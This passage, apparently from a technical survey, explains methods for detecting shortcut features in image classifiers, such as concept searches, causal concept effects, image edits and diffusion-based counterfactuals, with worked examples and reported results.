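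Only the study's small networks for coloured digits probably started from random weights, since their description mentions no pre-training. In the networks trained on skewed colours, the flagged concepts correlated with colour more than the other concepts did. But suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the search. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and digit shape were too entangled to remove one without the other. The search also never flagged a concept for the digit nine, whose colour was grey, perhaps because the networks treated grey as the default and had no separate concept for it.

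They also ran the search on networks trained with balanced colours, a control that most detection studies lack. At the 0.55 threshold, the search still flagged one or two concepts per network on average, although none scored above 0.7. A stricter threshold would avoid these false alarms but also miss weaker shortcuts.

The reasoning behind the score may also hold less well for networks trained from scratch on small datasets. It assumes that the network detects the shape of a cat it misclassifies and lacks only the shortcut. If the network has barely learned shape, the correcting step may also add shape concepts, and shape, the core feature, could then score as highly as fur colour.

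## Testing a named feature by editing the image

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on fur colour can change the fur colour in a photograph and run the classifier again. The original photograph and the edited copy, called the counterfactual image, stand in for the two versions of the animal in the earlier formula for reliance, which differ only in colour. The auditor repeats the edit on many photographs and records the average change in the output and the share of predictions that flip.

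### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average change. For a property C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect on a classifier f is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over images x. The expression do(C = 1) means that somebody makes the property present in every image, whatever the image showed before.

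In the cat-and-dog task, let C be dark fur and f the probability of "cat". The table gives invented outputs for four animals.

| Animal | Output with dark fur | Output with light fur | Change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | no |
| Cat B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | yes |
| Dog A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | no |
| Dog B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.57 | yes |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 50% |

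The causal concept effect is 0.35, and half of the predictions flip. An auditor needs both figures. The flip rate misses dog A, whose output changes by 25 percentage points without crossing 50%. The causal concept effect is an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If dark fur raised the output by 0.4 for cats and lowered it by 0.4 for dogs, the effect would be zero.

Calculating the effect separately for each class avoids this. Under the mixed rule described earlier (dark cats are "cat", everything else is "dog"), the effect of dark fur is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, so the overall average of 0.5 describes neither class.

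Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on images of a single coloured bar, whose colour a computer can change exactly. They trained small networks with three fully connected layers to classify the bar's orientation, and they mention no pre-training. The last column below compares the average outputs for unedited images of red and green bars.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal concept effect of colour | Difference without editing |
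|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignored colour, but its outputs for red and green bars still differed by 0.21 because more of the red bars were horizontal. Goyal and colleagues found that, with enough training data, a network could ignore colour even when 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. TCAV, the concept method described earlier, still gave colour its maximum score of 1.0 for that network.

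### Ways to make the edit

The simplest edit is to paste an object into the image. Goyal and colleagues pasted the same object, at the same size and position, into pictures of bathrooms and showers. When 95% of the bathrooms and 5% of the showers in the training set contained the object, its effect on the output was 0.60. They chose bathrooms and showers because these scenes are easy to confuse. With more distinct scenes, the classifiers learned to ignore the object. The classifiers were ResNet-50s pretrained on Places, a large collection of scene photographs.

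An auditor can remove an object by covering it with a grey box or by painting over it with an inpainting model, a program that fills in missing parts of a picture. Some artificial datasets allow exact removal. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use UrbanCars, whose pictures consist of a car, a background and a second object in separate layers. They remove the second object by restoring the background beneath it.

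They swap backgrounds in Waterbirds in a similar way. If F is the bird, A a mask that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and B′ a new background, the edited image is

x′ = A·F + (1 − A)·B′.

The bird's pixels stay the same, while a land background gives way to a water background or the reverse.

Replacing a cue with its opposite is a stronger test than removing it. The linear classifier from the section on attribution maps had the score f = x₁ + 1.8·x₂, so a majority cat with values (1, 2) scores 4.6. Setting the shortcut x₂ to zero lowers the score to 1.0, and the classifier still answers "cat". Reversing x₂ to −2 lowers the score to −2.6, and the answer changes to "dog". An auditor who only removed the cue would see no change in the answer, even though the classifier gets every minority cat wrong.

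An auditor can sometimes photograph a real change instead of editing the image. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, which also contains the grey-hair test, researchers rotated a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. The pre-trained model CLIP matched the toys to their correct names best from the side and worst from the front or back.

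### Tennis rackets and people

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) apply the test to objects that often appear together. Their method, SPIRE, uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined each object. About 99% of the training photographs with a tennis racket also show a person, compared with 54% of all photographs.

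A ResNet-18 fine-tuned from pre-trained weights detected 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. All its false detections of rackets were in photographs with people. A gap like this could arise because rackets photographed alone are smaller or partly hidden. SPIRE therefore removes the people from photographs that show both and leaves the racket in place. This changed the prediction in 63% of cases. In one such photograph, the network no longer detected the racket once the person was removed, even though an attribution map could have led a reader to think that the person did not matter.

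SPIRE divides photographs into four kinds, according to whether they show a racket and whether they show a person. Adding or removing one object turns one kind into another. A classifier that relies only on the racket should respond as follows:

| Original photograph | Edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | remove person | still "racket" |
| Racket and person | remove racket | changes to "no racket" |
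| Racket only | add person | still "racket" |
| Person only | add racket | changes to "racket" |
| Neither | add person | still "no racket" |
| Neither | add racket | changes to "racket" |

SPIRE uses only the edit in the first row to find shortcuts. Plumb and colleagues used other removals and additions as a check. They did this for 13 pairs of objects, building training sets in which the correlation between the two objects varied in strength. For five of the pairs, accuracy on balanced images hardly fell even when the correlation was almost perfect. For the other eight, the edits showed more reliance on the second object as the correlation grew stronger, whether positive or negative.

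They then ran the removal test on about 2,700 pairs of objects in the full dataset. In 29 pairs, removing the second object changed the prediction for the first at least 40% of the time. One of these pairs was toothbrush and person. People were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in other photographs, so counting how often the two appeared together in the training images would not have revealed this pair. Another was tie and cat, which appear together less often than chance would predict.

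A grey box could change the prediction by making the picture look odd. But across all the pairs, covering an object changed the prediction only 10% of the time on average, so the odd look is unlikely to explain most of the 63%. That average includes boxes of many sizes, and a tennis player often fills much of the picture, so a stricter control would cover an equally large area elsewhere in the same photograph.

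### Counting flips by segment

Labelling every object by hand is slow, so Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, use a segmentation model to divide each picture into named regions such as "rock" or "sky". Their program edits one region at a time, runs the classifier again and counts how often editing regions with each name changes the predicted class.

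Counting flipped predictions across all images can mislead when some regions are much more common than others, so the flip rate among images where the region was found is a better measure of reliance. In one test, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the training photographs of horses and trained a classifier to separate horses from zebras. They do not state its starting weights. Painting over the watermark flipped the prediction in 1.2% of all training images, ranking it seventh, behind trees at 5.3%. But among images where the segmentation model had found a watermark, painting over it flipped 24.5% of predictions, compared with 16.3% for trees in images where it had found trees.

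Even by that measure, the watermark hardly stood out from banners, at 23.8%. The program also painted over watermarks but only blurred the other regions. Hinns and Martens point out that blurring changes still water little but fur a lot, so the percentages for different regions are not directly comparable.

In another test, they trained a small convolutional network to recognise actions such as climbing and diving, and did not mention any pre-training. All the training pictures of climbing showed rock walls. The network classified 99% of the training images correctly, but only 21% of test images with different surroundings. When they blurred regions of the climbing pictures, rock accounted for 46% of the flips in the network's prediction. This is consistent with a background shortcut, though rock appears in most of these pictures and so had more chances to cause a flip.

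With more than two classes, the class predicted after the edit is also informative. Hinns and Martens gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour and trained a simple convolutional network, again without mentioning pre-training. When they changed the background of a "4" to the colour used for "5", the network predicted "5". Damage to the image could have changed the prediction from "4", but it would not explain why the new prediction matched the new colour.

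### Changing fur colour by degrees

Penzel and Denzler make the edit gradually. They give an image-editing model a photograph and an instruction such as "change the fur color to black". It is a diffusion model, which produces a picture by repeatedly predicting noise and removing it. At each step, it makes one prediction with the instruction, e_c, and one without it, e₀, and combines them as

e = e₀ + s·(e_c − e₀).

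A larger number s makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. Raising s from about 1 to 15 gives a series of pictures in which a light dog gradually turns black.

They trained three ConvMixer networks on cat and dog photographs: one on mixed fur colours, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only dark dogs and light cats. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a small ConvMixer trained for 100 epochs. It mentions no pre-trained weights for this experiment, although it names ImageNet weights in other experiments that use them. The three networks therefore probably started from random weights, but neither version states this.

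The table shows their accuracy on three test sets.

| Training images | Mixed colours | Dark cats, light dogs | Dark dogs, light cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed colours | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |

Reversing the colours lowered the two biased networks' accuracy by 48 and 44 points. This suggests, by the formula in the section on group errors, that colour alone determined the predictions for a little under half of the images.

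Penzel and Denzler then darkened the fur of one light dog. The prediction changed from "dog" to "cat" for the network trained on dark cats, and from "cat" to "dog" for the one trained on dark dogs. The network trained on mixed colours predicted "dog" throughout, although its output for "cat" rose. Darkening the background instead of the fur changed none of the three networks' predictions.

To put a number on the response, they calculate the expected property gradient magnitude,

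score = (1/n) Σᵢ |∂f/∂c (cᵢ)|,

where c₁ to cₙ are equally spaced strengths of the edit. They estimate each gradient from the outputs for neighbouring pictures in the series. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. With only two pictures, the score is the size of the difference between their outputs, which is the causal concept effect for one image without its sign.

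A longer series can reveal a response that reverses direction. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person with brown hair. An age classifier's confidence in "young" might fall as the hair turns grey, then recover as it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown and white hair would miss the drop.

| Training images | Fur score | Background score | Flip when fur changes |
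|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed colours | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | yes |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | yes |

For this dog, the fur score hardly separates the unbiased network from the biased ones. The range of edit strengths given in the earlier version works out to 92 pictures. A single switch from 0 to 1 over 92 pictures gives a score of about 0.0109, almost exactly what the biased networks scored. The unbiased network's score implies a total movement of about 0.9. The score adds up movement in both directions, and this network's output never crossed 0.5, so the output must have gone both up and down to reach that total.

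The networks differed more clearly over many images. When Penzel and Denzler lightened all the dark cats in the test set, the average score was 0.0015 for the unbiased network, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

### The permutation test

Random jumps in the output can also produce a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times, recalculate the score each time and check whether the original score is unusual.

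Suppose the outputs for five pictures are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average difference between neighbours is 0.25. In the shuffled order 0, 0.75, 0.25, 1, 0.5, it is 0.625. A steady trend gives a lower average than most shuffled versions, while a regular zigzag can give a higher one, so the test checks for both unusually low and unusually high averages. Of the 120 possible orders of these five outputs, only the rising and falling ones have an average as low as 0.25, which gives a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. With 92 pictures, the p-value for a steady trend can easily fall below the researchers' threshold of 0.01.

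The test shows that the output changes systematically with the edit, but the effect can still be tiny. All three background scores in the table are statistically significant, including the score of 0.00006, so an auditor has to judge the size of the effect separately.

### Predicting whether an edit will flip the answer

Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The task was to predict, for 150 test images per class, whether changing the fur colour would change the network's predicted class. For each attribution method, they measured how much the attribution map changed between the original and edited images. They set each method's threshold to maximise its accuracy.

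| Training images | Property gradient score | Attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed colours | 86.1% | 84.7% to 84.8% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 84.3% | 58.6% to 67.7% |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 82.2% | 56.5% to 67.1% |

For the biased networks, the score was right in 82% to 84% of cases, and the attribution methods were right in 57% to 68%. The similar results for the unbiased network probably occurred because its answers rarely flipped, so always predicting "no flip" would do well.

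The comparison favours the score because the score is computed from the network's outputs along the same edit. An auditor who has those outputs can see whether the answer changed and doesn't need to predict it. The result still supports the earlier finding that attribution maps are a poor guide to reliance, and the score remains useful for edits that change the outputs without changing the answer.

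### Coloured patches on skin images

The same method works with a simpler edit. Some photographs of harmless moles show a colourful patch stuck to the skin beside the mole, and a classifier can learn to treat the patch as a sign that there is no melanoma. Penzel and Denzler fine-tuned four architectures from ImageNet weights rather than training them from scratch. They used one training set in which half of the moles had patches and another in which none did.

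They then blended patches into photographs of ten melanomas that the networks had classified correctly, raising the opacity from 0 to 1. They used five patches for each melanoma.

| Architecture | Score after training with patches | Score after training without patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.00531 | 0.00061 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00495 | 0.00018 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00519 | 0.00001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00208 | 0.00016 |

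Adding the patch had at least eight times as much effect on the networks trained with patches beside moles as on those trained without patches. With the patch added, the ResNet-18 in the first group classified the melanomas as harmless on average. The second group serves as a control. The patch hardly affected these networks even though their skin images had contained none, so its unfamiliarity alone can't explain the flips.

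Networks that kept their ImageNet weights were more sensitive to the patch than those fine-tuned on skin images without patches, and the difference ranged from slight to large. Penzel and Denzler suggest that attention to colour helps with ImageNet and that fine-tuning on these patch-free images reduces that attention.

### Edits that change something else

An edit test is reliable only if the edit changes the named feature and little else. When Penzel and Denzler prompted the editing model to darken the background without changing the fur, it sometimes changed the animal more than the background, and in one case it replaced the animal. They switched to a simple filter that darkened or brightened pixels towards the edges of the picture. At the filter's strongest settings, even the unbiased network classified some dogs as cats, probably because the filter also changed the animals.

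Hinns and Martens had similar trouble when they replaced the water in photographs of rowing boats with grass. The edit flipped about 70% of the predictions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probably from random weights because ImageNet was the task itself. But in at least one picture, the inpainting model also altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text across the grass. They found such errors hard to detect automatically, but less serious when the edited region was small and the inpainting model was given no instruction about what to paint.

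The editing model may also have learned the correlation under test. Goyal and colleagues trained generative models on the classifier's own training images and warn that such a model might add cars when asked for bicycles if the two often appear together. An edit can understate an effect. With the bars, the exact effect of colour was 0.58 at the strongest skew. Generating both versions of each picture gave an estimate of 0.59, but comparing a real picture with a generated counterpart gave only 0.30. With the pasted objects, the exact effect was 0.69, and the two methods gave 0.65 and 0.35.

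When an image is edited gradually, equal steps in s do not produce equal steps in colour. Penzel and Denzler found that one animal might darken early in the series and another late. A score per step therefore depends on the editing model as well as the classifier, so it is safest to compare classifiers on the same edited images.

Wang and Lu check their edits before looking at how the network responds. In pictures built from layers, they require the average change outside the edited region to be at most 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They also inspect 100 random pairs for each type of edit and revise the procedure if more than five are faulty.

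### Cues that persist inside the network

Wang and Lu's experiments remove a cue from the network's internal activations after the network has processed the image. They do not test editing the cue out of the image itself, though the paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", might suggest that such editing fails to remove the cue's influence.

They run the network on an original picture and on a copy without the cue. At one layer, they replace the original run's activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the network finish. They measure how much of the cue's effect this undoes:

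W = (z_original − z_replaced) / (z_original − z_edited),

where each z is the score for the class predicted from the original picture. Suppose this score is 8 for the original and 5 for the edited copy. If replacing the activations lowers it to 5.3, W is 0.9 and most of the effect has gone. If the score only falls to 7.7, W is 0.1.

Wang and Lu count a cue as locked in once W stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. This happened in 86% to 93% of the cases they analysed, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. They used ResNet-50s and vision transformers that started from ImageNet weights, so the lock-in depth may differ in networks trained from scratch.

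These results mean that replacing activations only at the cue's original location in a late layer can make a real shortcut look unimportant. They do not undermine tests that edit the input, because a network that never receives the cue cannot spread information about it to other locations. Wang and Lu selected cases in which removing the cue from the picture lowered the score by at least 0.5, so their percentages do not measure how often classifiers rely on such cues.

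One of their comparisons, on Waterbirds, shows how much the choice of edit matters. They removed the background cue from the input and compared the network's prediction with its prediction for their reference picture without the cue. The difference between the two predictions was still 36% of what it had been before the edit. A fixed network gives identical outputs for identical pictures, so the two supposedly cue-free pictures must have differed.

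### Control edits

Control edits help to separate the effect of the named feature from the effect of the editing. Goyal and colleagues propose two. The first changes the core feature, which should have a large effect. On coloured digits, changing the digit altered each of the ten class probabilities by 0.152 on average, out of a maximum of 0.2 for a complete switch from one digit to another. The second changes a property that should have no effect. When Goyal and colleagues assigned a meaningless property to a random half of the images, its measured effect was 0.003. Failing either control suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate can still be wrong after passing both.

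For fur colour, an auditor could tell the editing model to recolour a dark cat in the same dark shade. Any change in the classifier's prediction would then come from the editing and not from a new colour. Recolouring dark cats light and light cats dark would help show whether the prediction follows the colour or changes whenever the image looks edited. The auditor could also compare the results with those from a network trained on balanced colours, as in Penzel and Denzler's experiment.

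The auditor also has to decide what the named feature includes, for example whether an edit from male to female should change hair length. The edits by Jung and colleagues did not change it.

All these tests require someone to name a feature first, unlike methods that search for an edit automatically. SPIRE's 2,700 pairs covered only objects that COCO's annotators had outlined, so the search could not have found a shortcut based on colour or lighting. Hinns and Martens's main segmentation model had 133 labels, none of them for watermarks. To test the watermark they had planted, they added a second model and prompted it with the word "watermark".

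## Searching for the smallest change that flips a prediction

An auditor who has no particular feature in mind can reverse the edit test by choosing the output first and searching for an edit that produces it. For a photograph of a light dog, the auditor might choose "cat" and use an optimiser to find the most similar realistic picture that the classifier labels "cat". If that picture shows the same dog with dark fur, the search has identified fur colour as a possible shortcut without the auditor having to specify it.

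### The objective

Most of these methods minimise the sum of a prediction loss and a weighted distance. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, give the general form as

x′ = argmin ℓ(f(x̃), y′) + λ·d(x̃, x),

where x is the original photograph, x̃ a candidate picture, y′ the desired answer and f the classifier. The loss ℓ is small when the classifier gives the desired answer, and d measures how far the candidate is from the original. A large λ keeps the picture similar but may leave the answer unchanged. A small λ makes a flip more likely but allows changes that the flip did not need.

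The linear classifier from the section on attribution maps shows what such a search can reveal. Its score for "cat" is f = x₁ + 1.8x₂. In every image, the core pixel x₁ is 1 or −1, and the corner pixel x₂, which carries the shortcut, is 2 or −2. A majority cat (1, 2) scores 4.6. Only three other images exist:

| Change | Image | Distance from original | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core pixel reversed | (−1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.6 | cat |
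| Corner pixel reversed | (1, −2) | 4.0 | −2.6 | dog |
| Both reversed | (−1, −2) | 4.5 | −4.6 | dog |

The nearest image that flips the prediction differs only in the corner pixel and still shows a cat, so the classifier is using the corner pixel as a shortcut. If it used only the core pixel, the nearest image that flips the prediction would be (−1, 2), which shows a dog.

An optimiser that may choose any pixel values stops instead at about (−0.08, 0.05), which is only 2.2 away from the original and on the boundary between the two answers. It changes both pixels, and no animal in the collection looks like the result.

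### Why a search over pixels returns noise

The problem is much worse with real photographs because they have so many pixels to adjust. A 256×256 colour picture consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose that a classifier gives a picture of a dog a score of 2 for "dog", and that changing any single number raises or lowers the score by 0.002 times the change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the optimiser shifts every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Together, these shifts lower the score by 196,608 × 0.002 × 0.01, or about 3.9, so it drops to −1.9 and the prediction flips.

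The shift is less than 3 steps on the usual scale of 255, too small to notice. The noisy picture is at a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √196,608, or about 4.4, from the original. Darkening 10,000 pixels of fur by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 × √30,000, or about 87. The noisy picture is therefore roughly 20 times closer to the original than the dark dog, so the optimiser selects it. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. It shows that noise can fool the classifier, but the auditor learns nothing from it about fur or shape.

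Changing the distance measure does not solve this problem. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that a penalty that allows only a few pixels to change would rule out simple changes to the whole picture, such as different lighting.

The usual solution is a generative model, a network trained on many images to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into a realistic image G(z). The optimiser then adjusts z instead of the pixels. The generator can produce only images similar to its training images, so it cannot produce most patterns of noise.

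### Hair colour and gender in xGEMs

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, combined these parts into an early test for shortcuts. They train a generator, together with an encoder that finds the latent code of a given photograph. Starting from that code, gradient descent lowers

L(x, G(z)) + λ·ℓ(f(G(z)), y′),

where L measures the difference between the photograph and the generated picture. The search ends when the classifier's answer changes to y′.

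To test the method, Joshi and colleagues trained two ResNets to tell black hair from blond in CelebA. They trained one on all portraits with either hair colour, and the other on a skewed selection in which every black-haired person was male and every blond person female. They do not mention pre-training, but they do not state the starting weights either. A separate network classified the gender of each face before and after the search. They adjusted this network to have the same error rates for both hair colours, and it classified about 99% of real portraits correctly.

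The table shows how often the apparent gender changed when the search flipped the predicted hair colour.

| Original face | Classifier trained on all portraits | Classifier trained on skewed portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All faces | 17.0% | 43.2% |

The skew raised the figure only for black-haired men and blond women, as expected if the classifier used gender as a shortcut. If a classifier associates women with blond hair, changing a black-haired man into a woman moves its prediction towards "blond". A black-haired woman already has the gender that the classifier associates with blond hair, so the search has to change something else.

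The classifier trained on all portraits is an imperfect control because that collection is also skewed. The table's group and overall figures imply that men were about 52% of the black-haired people but only 6% of the blond ones. The 45.5% for black-haired men could come from that classifier's reliance on gender, or from a generator that had seen few blond men. Joshi and colleagues used the same method for both classifiers, so the difference of 26 percentage points over all faces is better evidence than either figure alone.

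The skewed classifier used more than gender. It classified 91.6% of a shared validation set correctly, compared with 99.3% for the other classifier. If that set had the same mix of people, sorting by gender alone would have got only about 68% right. In some of the skewed classifier's counterfactuals, the background changed more than the hair.

### One property at a time with StylEx

An xGEMs search can change every number in the latent code at once, so hair, gender and background may change together. StylEx, a 2021 method, is designed to separate these changes. It uses StyleGAN2, a generator whose internal "style" coordinates often each control one visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

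An ordinary generator may leave out details that matter to the classifier but hardly affect how realistic a picture looks. StylEx therefore uses the classifier when training its generator. The generator learns to rebuild a picture from the encoder's code for it and the classifier's output on it. One loss term penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and rebuilt pictures.

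The search for properties then works as follows, with "cat" as the desired answer:

1. Collect pictures that the classifier does not label "cat".
2. Shift each style coordinate up and down in every picture, and record the average change in the score for "cat".
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Set aside the pictures whose score this coordinate raised by more than a chosen amount, and repeat the search on the rest.

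Setting pictures aside helps with rare shortcuts, because a property that affects only a few pictures would otherwise have a very small average effect. The auditor gets a ranked list of properties, each illustrated by pictures before and after the change, and has to work out what each property is. In the fur-colour task, one coordinate might darken the coat and another shorten the muzzle. To explain a single picture, StylEx can add coordinate changes one by one until the prediction flips.

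### Searching with diffusion models

Diffusion models, like the one Penzel and Denzler used to change fur colour, have since largely replaced these generators because their pictures look more realistic. However, diffusion models are harder to steer, because the classifier learned from clean pictures and the picture being generated is noisy until the end.

DiME, from 2022, adds noise to the photograph up to an intermediate level, which preserves much of the layout, and then removes the noise in steps. At each step it generates a clean version of the picture, runs the classifier on that version, and uses the gradient of the objective to nudge the noisy picture towards the desired prediction. With the usual starting point of 60 steps, generating the clean versions alone takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps.

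FastDiME, which Weng, Pegios and colleagues introduced in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2024), replaces this inner loop with a single estimate,

x̄ₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε̄) / √ᾱₜ,

where xₜ is the noisy picture, ε̄ the noise that the model predicts in it, and ᾱₜ a number that falls from 1 for a clean picture towards 0 for pure noise. The estimate is blurred in the early steps but good enough to guide the search. For 1,000 CelebA portraits, the time fell from over 12 hours to 46 minutes. FastDiME also compares the estimate with the original partway through, marks the areas that differ clearly, and restores the original everywhere else. This mask keeps small, accidental changes out of the result.

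*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) chooses a new mask at every step. It computes which pixels affect the classifier's loss most and allows changes only around the top 5% or 10%. It is more than 30 times as fast as DiME. It also works on pairs of ImageNet classes such as cougar and cheetah, where it flipped at least 99.7% of predictions and DiME flipped none.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the photograph with noise once, at 60% photograph and 40% noise, and revises that mixture up to 15 times instead of following the path from noisy to clean. After each revision, another model predicts the clean picture in one step, and the search stops once the classifier gives the desired answer a probability of at least 85%. This made *FiRe* about three times as fast as MaskDiME.

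These gains make it practical to search from thousands of photographs. But the tests mostly measure whether the prediction flipped and whether the altered image looks realistic and similar to the original. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has labelled the correct counterfactuals, so such scores do not show that a method reveals the feature a classifier relies on. Both papers reuse face classifiers from earlier work, whose starting weights are unclear.

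In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) instead build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of named concepts between the two. Users can switch these concepts on or off, which makes the changes easier to interpret. However, the method explains the built-in classifier, so it does not help with an existing, separately trained network.

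### Measuring a shortcut with FastDiME

Weng and colleagues also use their search to measure a suspected shortcut. They train a second classifier to detect the suspected feature and use it to guide the search instead of the audited classifier. The search adds a pacemaker to a chest X-ray or removes one, and they then run the audited classifier on both versions.

To check the procedure, they built three training sets for each of four tasks, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the condition also had the shortcut feature, as did 0%, 25% or 50%, respectively, of the images without the condition. The audited classifiers were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, so the figures are not evidence about training from scratch. The table gives the average absolute change in output, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the search reversed the shortcut feature in balanced test images.

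| Task | Shortcut feature | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grew with the skew in every task. The classifiers had learned the shortcuts. After training on the most skewed sets, their AUROC was 0.98 on test images with the same skew but only 0.58 to 0.70 on balanced ones. Weng and colleagues found the same trend with two newer architectures.

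The last column gives results for classifiers trained on balanced sets, where the shortcut did not help predict the label. Their outputs still changed by up to 0.14, so an auditor who saw only the 0.17 for smiles at 75% could not tell whether it indicated reliance on the shortcut.

The signed average change is more informative. After fully skewed training, removing a pacemaker lowered the output by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26. After balanced training, both averages were within 0.02 of zero, so most of the 0.12 came from changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. For smiles, the balanced classifier's output fell by 0.09 when the search removed a smile and by 0.04 when it added one. With a smile shortcut, the two edits should move the output in opposite directions, so they had probably altered something else that the classifier associates with age.

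Comparing tasks is also risky. The chest-drain classifier lost as much AUROC on balanced images as the smile classifier (0.33), but its output changed less than half as much. Removing a drain lowered the output by only 0.04, while adding one raised it by 0.22. One possible explanation is that the search left traces of the drain behind.

### Checking whether other classifiers respond

Looking through thousands of counterfactual images takes time, and a person may overlook a small change. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) pass the images to other classifiers instead. If an image edited to lower one classifier's output for "pointy nose" also lowers another's output for "arched eyebrows", the two classifiers probably use some of the same features.

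They encode a photograph and move its latent code against the gradient of the first classifier, the base classifier, until that classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. They then calculate the relative change,

R = [f₁(x′) − f₁(x̂)] / [f_b(x′) − f_b(x̂)],

where f_b is the base classifier, f₁ another classifier, x′ the counterfactual image and x̂ the generator's copy of the original. Comparing x′ with the copy and not with the photograph keeps flaws in the generator's copying out of the result. If "pointy nose" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and "arched eyebrows" from 0.8 to 0.5, R is 0.5. A value near 0 means that the second classifier did not respond, and a negative value means that it moved the other way.

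Cohen and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding 0.3 times the output for "arched eyebrows" to the output for "smiling". On an example image, R for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This is an easy test because they checked for the shortcut with the same eyebrow classifier they had used to plant it. They used ready-made face classifiers and do not report the classifiers' initial weights.

On the unaltered face classifiers, the measure did not always match the correlations in the data. "Male" and "big nose" often occur together in CelebA, but counterfactuals for one hardly changed the output of the other's classifier. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated, yet their classifiers' outputs changed together.

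Results on Waterbirds were in the expected order. The test images paired birds with backgrounds so that the background was misleading.

| Training method | Relative change, water background | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Three classifiers is a small sample, and work on this benchmark usually starts from ImageNet weights. The 0.25 for Group DRO also looks high for a classifier that did so well on misleading backgrounds. The generator may partly explain this, as Cohen and colleagues found that it had difficulty changing the birds' features.

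On CelebA, the relative change between "blond hair" and "male" was only −0.05 after ordinary training, although gender is a well-known shortcut there. The searches began with faces that the classifier had labelled blond. In the xGEMs test, searches from blond faces also rarely changed the gender when the classifier was trained on all the portraits, while searches from black-haired men often did. An auditor should therefore search in both directions.

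The method can raise false alarms. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, classifiers for cows and chickens both treat a beach as evidence against the animal, so their outputs would move together although cows and chickens have little in common. The method can also miss a shortcut. If a cow classifier responds only to beaches and a beach classifier responds only to cows, replacing the beach changes the first output but not the second. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers for the same concept, each trained on different data.

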